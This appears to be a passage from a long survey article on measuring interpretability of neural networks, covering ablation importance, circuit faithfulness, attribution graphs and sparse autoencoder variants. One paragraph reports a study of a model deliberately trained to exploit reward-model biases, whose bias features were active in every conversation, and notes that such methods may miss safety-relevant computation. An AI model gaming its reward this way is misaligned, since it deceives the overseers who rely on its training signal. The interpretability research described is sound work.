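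φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out unit i. In the example, whichever unit comes first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

| Network | Effect of removing A alone | Effect of removing B alone | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
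| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both units are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Shapley values always add up to the network's total performance above the starting point, while the effects of single ablations add up to 0 in the first row and 2 in the second. But the Shapley values are the same for both networks, so a researcher who wants to know how the units work together still needs the ablations.

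This can change the conclusion about the averaging claim. Add a third unit, C, that contributes 0.1 independently. Suppose the explanations of A and B score 0.3 each and the explanation of C scores 0.9. The plain mean is 0.5. Weighted by single ablation, the mean is 0.9, because only C has any weight. Weighted by Shapley value, it is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.09)/1.1, or about 0.35. Single ablation therefore makes the important units look well explained, when they are actually the poorly explained ones. If hard-to-explain units tend to have more backups than easy ones, which none of these studies tested, ablation studies could miss the relationship that critics describe.

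Exact Shapley values take too much computation for a real model, because they require measuring the network's performance with every possible subset of units. Twenty units have about a million subsets, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can sample random orders instead. One order of 144 heads takes about 145 runs per input, roughly as many as ablating every head once, so 1,000 orders take about 1,000 times as many. In the example with A and B, 1,000 orders would give each value a standard error of about 0.016. Sampling doesn't solve the problem of unnatural states, because many of the runs have half or more of the units missing, which is much further from normal operation than a single ablation.

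In simple cases, conductance can substitute for ablation and take less compute. If the output is the sum of the activations of units A and B, capped at 1, and both activations rise together from 0 to 1, the output levels off halfway. The gradient for each unit is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each has a conductance of ½. An ordinary gradient, taken when both units are fully active, would be 0.

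Researchers can also ablate units in pairs. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, which is few enough to test, but ablating pairs won't reveal a function that three heads can each perform alone. If researchers already know one member of a group they suspect is redundant, they can ablate the whole group, as Gong and colleagues did.

### Super weights

Super weights, at the other extreme, are single parameters whose removal wrecks a language model. Yu and colleagues described them in 2024 and found them by looking for spikes in activations. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that they are critical in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. But the effect isn't universal, and a large weight isn't necessarily a super weight. In two models, zeroing the largest weights had no effect on any of three measures.

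A part that is essential to everything the model does may reveal very little about any particular thing it does. For example, the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B are essential to those models but carry almost no information about the text.

Such parts could dominate a weighted score. Suppose zeroing one unit raises the loss by 5.0, while zeroing any one of 100 others raises it by 0.01. The first unit has five-sixths of the total importance. If its explanation, "large on the first token", scores 0.95 and the explanations of the others each score 0.3, the plain mean is 0.31 and the weighted mean is 0.84. The easiest explanation contributes nearly all of the weighted score, even though weighting by importance was supposed to stop easy explanations from inflating it.

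Resampling from the same position in other texts would help identify this kind of unit. If its value is almost the same in every text, swapping in a value from another text does almost nothing, and the unit's measured importance falls close to zero. A model weight is the same on every input, so a researcher would have to resample the activation it produces. Neither answer is wrong. An engineer who wants to compress the model needs to know that the part must be kept, while someone who wants to know why the model chose one answer over another needs to find the parts whose values differ between inputs that lead to each answer.

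### What an importance figure needs to state

An importance score from ablation means little unless the reader knows the outcome measured, the inputs, the replacement value and whether the researchers removed the parts alone or together. For example, an importance of 0.28 for the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small means that zeroing all three together changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by an average of 0.28 logits on name-completion prompts.

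Changing any of these can change the result. An overall average can hide severe damage to one class, as it did for the unit that detects beds. Replacing a component's activation with the optimal constant might do a fraction of the damage that replacing it with zero does, and removing its backups as well would do far more. For SAE features, the figure should also be reported with whether the ranking holds across training runs.

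A study that reports an importance-weighted score should therefore calculate it with at least two replacement values and ablate groups of likely substitutes as well as single units. If the weighted mean is above the plain mean under one method and below it under another, the study hasn't established whether the important parts are explained better than the rest.

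## Do circuit studies avoid the problem?

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. They usually find it by ablation, so they include parts that affect the output on that task, whether or not those parts are easy to describe. Circuit studies therefore seem to weight parts by importance. How well this works depends on which parts the researchers consider, how they test the circuit and which task they choose to explain.

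### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the best-known circuit in a language model, using a name-completion task that many later ablation studies borrowed. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

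They worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced the signal it sends directly to the output with its signal on a prompt containing three unrelated names, then measured the change in the logit difference. This identified a few late heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence. They repeated the step on the inputs to those heads and found other heads that steer them away from the repeated name, and then heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads and follows a procedure that a person can state: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one.

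Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself by replacing every other head's output with that head's average over prompts containing three unrelated names. They then applied three tests.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. Its logit difference was 0.46 lower, so it kept 87% of the original. Later studies often subtract the performance that remains when researchers ablate everything:

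faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

If the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.0 and an empty circuit 2.0, the circuit keeps 75% of the full model's raw score but only half of its improvement over the empty circuit.

A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after researchers remove the same heads from both. If a model has two duplicate routes to an answer, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that route from both leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still answers correctly. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind, produced only small mismatches. But the circuit failed the hardest test, a search for the sets that produced the largest mismatches, which reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

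The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its contribution. With that set removed, each head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This rules out heads that contribute nothing, but 1% is a low threshold.

Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse account. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit, though they knew the model had both. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit.

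The circuit also contains no neuron layers, and these ran as usual whenever it was tested. Knocking out any one of them except the first did little harm, but knocking out all of those after the first left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore measures how much the chosen heads account for while a large, unexplained part of the network that the task requires is still working. The researchers selected parts by causal effect, but only from those they considered.

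### How much the score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the circuit with other reasonable settings. Ablating connections between parts instead of whole heads raised faithfulness substantially. Replacing ablated activations with ones from other prompts, instead of with averages, tended to lower it, and so did ablating at every position in the sentence. Scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit rates the wrong name as more likely, to above 100%, where its margin for the right name is larger than the full model's. The setting that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%.

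A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging across prompts comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.25 for the model and 2.0 for the circuit, a score of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

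An average can also hide failures on individual prompts, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as in causal scrubbing. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

Some of the disagreement is about what the task includes. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer built from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, so it belongs in the circuit only when ablation means zeroing. Three automatic methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit. All three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues had them assign scores to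 connections and compared the results with the circuit defined by the type of ablation the methods used.

### Several circuits can fit

More than one circuit can get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR.

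The problem grew with network size, with the median number of circuit readings per network rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

These counts overstate the number of meaningfully different explanations, because two circuits that differ by only one connection are counted separately. The number also fell when a network had to learn several logic functions at once, up to about four, and language models learn far more than that. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it does.

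Stricter tests can narrow the choice of circuit. In the toy network of the forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one had the highest score for completeness. Single ablations can miss backups, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also restores parts during a corrupted run, where one intact route is enough to recover the answer.

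### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark that fixes the prompts, the replacement activations and the metric, so that different ways of finding circuits can compete on equal terms. Each method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The main score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, taken across the whole range of sizes, so lower is better. These are the best scores from the original comparison:

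| Task | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | not tested |
| Multiple choice, answer stated in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| School science, easy questions | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| School science, hard questions | 0.18 | not tested |
| Random circuits | 0.74–0.75 | 0.68–0.69 |

In Llama, the two heavily studied tasks have the best scores and the hard science questions have the worst, but difficulty isn't the only possible reason. About half of the gap between the indirect-object task and the hard science questions already appears on multiple-choice questions that need no knowledge ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). That task had only 110 training examples, compared with 10,000 for the indirect-object task. In Gemma, easy science questions scored almost as well as the indirect-object task.

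The score also gives small circuits very little weight. Circuits with at most 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the range, so a method could fail to find a working circuit that small and still score about 0.01. Llama's result on indirect objects would therefore be possible even if the task needed a circuit far too large for a person to read. A method can also score well without describing what any of the parts do.

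Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a particular indirect-object circuit, so they knew which connections belonged to it. The best method distinguished those connections from the others with an AUROC of 0.81. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, one at a time, scored 0.28, which is worse than random scores. The same method was among the best on GPT-2 small. They ran it on fewer examples, and they note that ablating connections separately may not predict the effect of removing many together.

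*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods from three teams. The gains were small where scores were already good, for example from 0.03 to 0.02 (lower is better) on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. On multiple choice in Llama, one new method scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for an older method. None of the new methods had a score for the hard science questions.

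Arad and colleagues also report a second measure that averages faithfulness itself, so circuits score higher when they outperform the model. On indirect objects in Gemma-2 it reached 3.20, so the circuits favored the right name about three times as strongly as the model did. The measure is useful for finding the parts that help with a task, but an explanation of the model also has to include the parts that make it worse at the task.

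### Attribution graphs

Heads and neuron layers do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built circuits from learned features instead. Their method uses a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict a neuron layer's output from its input. In their version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own neuron layer and every later one.

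Replacing all the neuron layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their original values and add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph shows these contributions. Error nodes contribute to later nodes but have no inputs or meaning of their own.

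The graph provides a measure of importance. Take the absolute size of every contribution, scale the contributions into each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The total influence of every node on every other is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A holds the direct contributions, A² the two-step paths, and so on. A node's importance is its total influence on the output.

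Two scores use these influences. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt entirely through features. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged across nodes with each weighted by its influence. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, while the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8 = 0.67.

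For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders that write only to their own layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Researchers then prune the graph until a person can read it. On another prompt, pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

The influences also predict ablation effects fairly well. One feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Predictions became much worse for effects many layers later.

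These scores come close to the importance-weighted average that the averaging claim requires, but they count a feature as explained even if no one can say what it does. They also miss how the model computes its attention patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to features for text following "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to. The method takes attention patterns as given, so this gap creates no error node and doesn't lower either score.

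In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases a biased sample. They also note that many features in a graph are "boring". In an addition problem, for example, many only register that the text is about numbers or make a number more likely as the next token. The model needs these features, so weighting by influence rightly gives them credit, but they don't explain how it chose the number. A graph can therefore score well largely because of parts that are important and easy to explain but aren't what the researchers wanted to understand.

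Researchers have since extended the method to other systems and behaviours. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces image generators and reports a median rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, between a graph's predictions and ablation effects. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph, while *ADAG* (2026) groups and describes the parts automatically. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, but skips prompts longer than 550 characters to keep the graphs manageable. This limit also selects what gets explained, and it could exclude many of the harder programs.

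### The choice of task

Wang and colleagues chose the indirect-object task partly because a simple, interpretable algorithm solves it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task with GPT-2 small, partly because its single-token answer is easy to score and researchers can compare their findings with the known circuit. Each choice is reasonable for one study. But if most studies make the same choice, researchers are selecting tasks in the way they avoided selecting parts, and this can inflate average faithfulness in the same way.

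Critics add that when a task has an obvious algorithm, researchers start with a hypothesis about how the model solves it, which they can't do for problems that programmers couldn't solve themselves. Mueller and colleagues took part of this objection into account. They chose two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively and two because they hadn't, and they warn that progress on reused tasks may not carry over to others.

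Wang and colleagues defend studying narrow cases by comparing them to model organisms in biology, where research on one species leads to discoveries about many. Their own study supports this comparison, since they came across the backup heads while explaining a simple task, and Rushing and Nanda later found that self-repair extends well beyond that task.

Simple cases can also expose mistakes that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Addition is so regular that Ameisen and colleagues could check what each feature did on every possible problem. They found that relying on example texts had led them to mislabel many features. For instance, they had labelled one feature as being for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They expect such errors to be much worse for features related to refusing requests, where no complete check exists.

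But finding a method's errors on easy tasks doesn't show how well it works on hard ones. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found heads that behaved in more complex ways. They also tested whether their circuit was useful, as a 2022 survey by Räuker and colleagues had recommended. The circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, so they wrote passages that repeat both names. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in control passages that repeated only the wrong name. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

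Famous circuits also become less useful for testing AI agents, because an agent that seems to rediscover one may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and refers to the published study, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

Work on harder behaviour partly supports both sides. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model started the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found such features in only about half of the poems examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also uses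 attribution graphs to study planning.

Researchers can study a harder task without explaining the hard part. For the science questions, Mueller and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. On the easy questions, swapping the activations that represented the letter changed Llama's answer as predicted in up to 100% of cases, and swapping those that represented the position did so in up to 84%. But the hypothesis doesn't cover how the model works out the position, which is where it would use its knowledge of science.

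Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and were surprised to find that features for those biases were active in every conversation with a user, whatever the subject. But they warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation in other cases, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

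## What happens when causal effect or loss is built into the method?

Researchers can respond to the complaint by keeping their existing units and weighting each explanation score by importance, or by training new units that matter to the model's output. A weighted average can show that the important features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are badly explained, but it can't add a feature that the SAE never learned. Training on the output might add it, but someone still has to check whether people can describe what was learned.

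### Weighting existing scores

Researchers could weight explanation scores by importance with few new tools, by ablating each feature they had scored and using the effect as its weight. Yet nobody appears to have published such a weighted average. The completeness score for attribution graphs comes close, but it doesn't require features to have descriptions. Delisle and Tan scored important and random features separately but didn't combine the scores into a weighted mean.

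Weighting can't fix a faulty score either. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing, the test that uses highlighted tokens. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that ignored the explanation and only counted the highlighted tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 when given the number of highlights in the wrong examples. The language-model judges, which had the explanation, reached 0.838.

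So the way researchers build the test items can reveal the answer. Explanations still contain information, since a different scoring model did much better with real explanations than with shuffled ones on ordinary passages. But if a counting rule can get the same score as a feature's explanation, multiplying that score by the feature's importance won't make it informative. Chen recommends publishing each score beside the best result from a rule that doesn't use the explanation.

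### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

Standard SAEs learn to reconstruct activations, and some of what they learn may describe the data better than it describes the model. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that most SAE features had no causal effect in small models trained on artificial grammars.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three training objectives:

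standard = squared error in the activations + sparsity penalty

end-to-end = KL divergence from the original output + sparsity penalty

end-to-end with later layers = KL divergence from the original output + squared error in later layers' activations + sparsity penalty

The sparsity penalty grows with the total strength of the active features. For the two end-to-end versions, the researchers insert the SAE's reconstruction into the language model, run the remaining layers, and compare the next-token probabilities with the original ones. The language model's own weights stay fixed. These are three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that damage the model about equally:

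| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active features. This supports the weighting claim because it suggests that squared error makes an SAE use features to represent variation that barely affects the output.

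But matching the output doesn't guarantee that the features are the ones the model uses. The SAE trained on output alone reproduced later layers' activations much worse than the standard one did. It also learned quite different features when Braun and colleagues changed the random seed, which suggests that many different sets of features can produce the same output through different computations. Adding the later-layer term largely fixed both problems.

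These features were not clearly harder to describe. When the SAEs had similar numbers of active features, automated explanation scores were about the same for standard SAEs and those trained with later layers. When they had similar loss, the SAEs trained with later layers scored higher in two of the three layers tested. But the scoring used only strongly activating passages, so it may have missed differences at weaker activations.

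It's less clear whether each feature has more influence. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added single feature directions to the model's activations and measured how much its predictions changed. Features trained on output alone changed the predictions least. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these features are spread more evenly across all directions, including those the model is less sensitive to.

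That test added features that were inactive in the passage, each at the same strength, whereas ablation removes a feature where it is active. If 27.5 active features together have the same effect as 69.4, each accounts on average for about 2.5 times as much of that effect, even if adding it elsewhere does little.

Later work suggests that standard SAEs miss less than the table implies. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error, then switched to a balanced mixture of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the increase in loss by 20–50%. At most sparsity levels, it matched or beat training on the mixture throughout.

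Karvonen also tried a rank-2 adjustment, which can change each of the SAE's weight matrices along only two directions, and it achieved more than half of the gain. A change this small can't add thousands of missing features, so much of the extra loss probably came from a simple error in the reconstruction. This is evidence against a strong form of the weighting claim, that squared error makes an SAE learn mostly the wrong features.

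The SAEs that Karvonen trained on the mixture throughout had similar loss but did worse on several practical tests, such as changing one fact without disturbing related ones. Karvonen suggests this may be because they were trained on consecutive tokens instead of shuffled ones. Another possibility is that their features follow the model's computation more closely but are more entangled, and current tests would penalise the entanglement.

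### Choosing features by their gradient

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept squared error as the loss but changed which features the SAE may use. They found that changes of the same size to GPT-2's activations could differ a thousandfold in their effect on its loss, depending on direction. An ordinary top-k SAE keeps the k features with the strongest activations. Their gradient SAE instead keeps the k features with the highest values of

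activation × (1 + β × |slope of the loss along the feature's direction|)

β is 100,000 because the slopes are tiny. A feature with an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.00001 scores 4 × (1 + 1) = 8. One with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.00005 scores 2 × (1 + 5) = 12, so the SAE selects the second feature, which has a weaker activation but more influence.

Olmo and colleagues added feature directions to the activations in layer 7 of GPT-2 small and measured how the probabilities of the tokens each direction pointed to changed. On average, the gradient SAE's features raised those probabilities more than five times as much as an ordinary top-k SAE's did, with less effect on other tokens. The most influential features were about equally strong in both SAEs, but the gradient SAE had a higher average because fewer of its features did almost nothing.

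Three human raters found the two kinds of feature similarly easy to interpret, and end-to-end features slightly harder. In these tests, gradient selection produced more influential features without visibly reducing interpretability, though the raters judged only 384 samples across all the SAEs.

The loss depends on which token actually comes next, and that token isn't available to the model when it computes the activation. The gradient SAE can therefore select features using information that the model doesn't have. This may account for part of the SAE's small advantage in loss, but it can't directly help in the steering test, which uses only the learned directions.

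### Decomposing contributions

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) decomposes units' effects on the output instead of their activations. Its method, CODEC, starts with the logit of an image network's top-ranked class. A channel's contribution is roughly its activation times the average slope of that logit over ten steps from a baseline, summed over the image. CODEC then uses an autoencoder to find modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

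Suppose a channel responds to polished wood. It may be equally active on an image of a violin and an image of a cat in front of a table. But it could contribute a lot to the predicted class for the violin and almost nothing for the cat, and only a decomposition of contributions would distinguish the two cases.

In the image classifier ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. For each class, they ablated the channels with the largest weights in the mode most closely tied to that class. They needed to ablate fewer channels to eliminate a class when they used modes learned from contributions than when they used modes learned from activations. For "black widow", removing 2% of the chosen channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected.

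Contribution modes also tracked image classes more closely than activation modes did, but the method partly guarantees this. Each contribution is measured towards the predicted class, so the autoencoder's input already contains information about the class. The ablation result is better evidence, although the researchers learned and tested the modes on the same set of images.

CODEC thus found more causal units, at least in this network. Ablations worked less well in a vision transformer, and the researchers have only analysed how the method would scale to language models. They also didn't score how easily people could describe the modes. Their examples include modes for "violin" that pick out shiny wood and hands.

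### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the network's weights. A weight matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another, can be written as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a piece as a mechanism that takes part in the computation only in some contexts.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, train a small extra network to predict each piece's causal importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. They then multiply the piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 may run at any strength, including none. The objective is

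loss = difference between the summed pieces and the original weights + output error with the pieces scaled at random + the same error when only one layer is scaled + penalty on total importance

The penalty pushes every g towards 0, but the output errors push g back up for the pieces the model needs. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks.

This definition handles redundancy better than ablating one part at a time. If either of two parts is enough on its own, marking both as unimportant would allow both to be scaled to nearly zero, which would damage the output. But the penalty favours marking only one as important, so the backup could still go unnoticed.

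*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. This version, VPD, adds a penalty on pieces that are important too often, and an adversary that searches for whichever strengths of the supposedly unimportant pieces damage the output most.

The adversary is meant to rule out a lookup table, in which each piece reproduces the model's output on one training example and is labeled unimportant on all the others. Removing all the unimportant pieces together would leave the output perfect, even though the pieces explain nothing. Leaving some of them partly switched on would ruin the output, so a method that tests many combinations should reject the lookup table.

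VPD had capacity for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, and an average of 205 were important at each token. When the researchers varied this capacity from half to four times its original size, the number of pieces used barely changed. Transcoders used nearly all the extra capacity and split many of their features. VPD seems to avoid this splitting, which inflates counts of explained units.

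The reconstruction is less impressive when only the important pieces run:

| What runs | Loss | Training compute for an equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversary also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that can wreck the output. It shifted the model's output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can exploit noise in parts that hardly matter in practice, but they would like much more robustness than this.

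To test how easy the pieces are to describe, the researchers gave a language model several passages on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The pieces scored about as well as the features of transcoders trained on activations, provided importance values below 0.1 were ignored. Transcoders trained on the output scored worse.

The same study gives the clearest evidence that training on a model's output can produce a replacement that computes that output differently from the original. It replaced all four of the model's neuron layers with transcoders trained on the model's output. When each transcoder read the original activations, as it had in training, the loss rose by as little as 0.18. When each read activations already altered by the earlier transcoders, the loss rose by roughly 3. Transcoders trained on altered activations did worse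 on the original ones, because they had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of copying what each layer does. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both arrangements, which is worse than the best transcoder result but much more consistent.

VPD's pieces still vary between runs. A piece's reading or writing direction had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with its closest match in another run. Output-trained transcoders had similar or lower values, while single-layer transcoders trained on activations reached 0.81. Training on activations apparently constrains the solution more, but a method can find the same features in every run even if the model doesn't use them.

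### Describing what a feature promotes

Researchers can also keep the same features and change the descriptions. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to describe a feature by its effects. VocabProj uses the model's weights, much as Liu and Deng did, to list the tokens that the feature's direction promotes and suppresses most. TokenChange strengthens the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

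One example is a feature that is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Neither fact describes the feature well by itself, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test a description of a feature's inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. To test a description of a feature's outputs, a judge read three sets of text, one generated with that feature strengthened and the others with two different features strengthened, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

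For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, conventional descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time and VocabProj 57%. For neurons in a Llama model, conventional descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time and VocabProj 71%. Combining both kinds of information generally gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues strengthened every feature until it shifted the predictions by a fixed amount, so their output test doesn't measure importance. The intervention scores from Paulo and colleagues don't measure it either.

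A feature's effects may also vary too much for a short description. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) removed individual features in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features tied to fixed information, such as factual attributes, tended to have structured effects in several directions, while features tied to context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects. A coverage figure based on output descriptions could therefore favour features that promote a recognisable set of words, just as one based on inputs favours features tied to single tokens.

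### Proofs and description length

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They judge an explanation by what it helps to prove about the model's accuracy and by how short the proof is. Running the model on every input always proves its accuracy, but a model that reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. An explanation of how the model works can justify checking far fewer cases, though the resulting guarantee is looser.

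The test models were small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Across 102 proof strategies and 151 random seeds, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

Easy units can't inflate this measure the way they inflate a plain average, because the proof has to account for everything the explanation leaves out, usually by assuming the worst case. This also makes the approach hard to scale. Suppose the explained parts favour the right answer by 3 logits, and unexplained noise in each of four layers could change that margin by up to 1. Noise of that size in random directions would typically add up to about 2, leaving the answer correct. But the worst case is 4, so the proof can't guarantee that the answer is correct. Gross and colleagues identify such compounding errors as a central obstacle.

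Description length is a looser way to reward short explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues use it to decide which pieces of the weights belong together in one component:

description length = Σ (times component is important) × (log₂ k + α × pieces in component)

With k components, log₂ k is the number of bits needed to name one of them. The setting α determines how much each piece adds to the cost. If two equally common pieces are important together a share c of the time, merging them shortens the description when

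α < c/(1 − c) × (log₂ k)/2

With 10,000 components, the limit is about 27 for pieces that coincide 80% of the time, but only 0.7 for pieces that coincide 10% of the time.

The bits needed to name a feature also count against the SAE with unlimited features that Gao and colleagues imagined. Picking one feature from 2⁴⁰ takes 40 bits each time. The formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, which is reasonable for a fixed dictionary and a large dataset but would be a serious omission if the dictionary grew with the data, as a lookup table does.

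People want to understand a network's computation, and a short description of the weights is not necessarily a short description of that computation. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure a proxy.

### Rare behaviour and gamed weights

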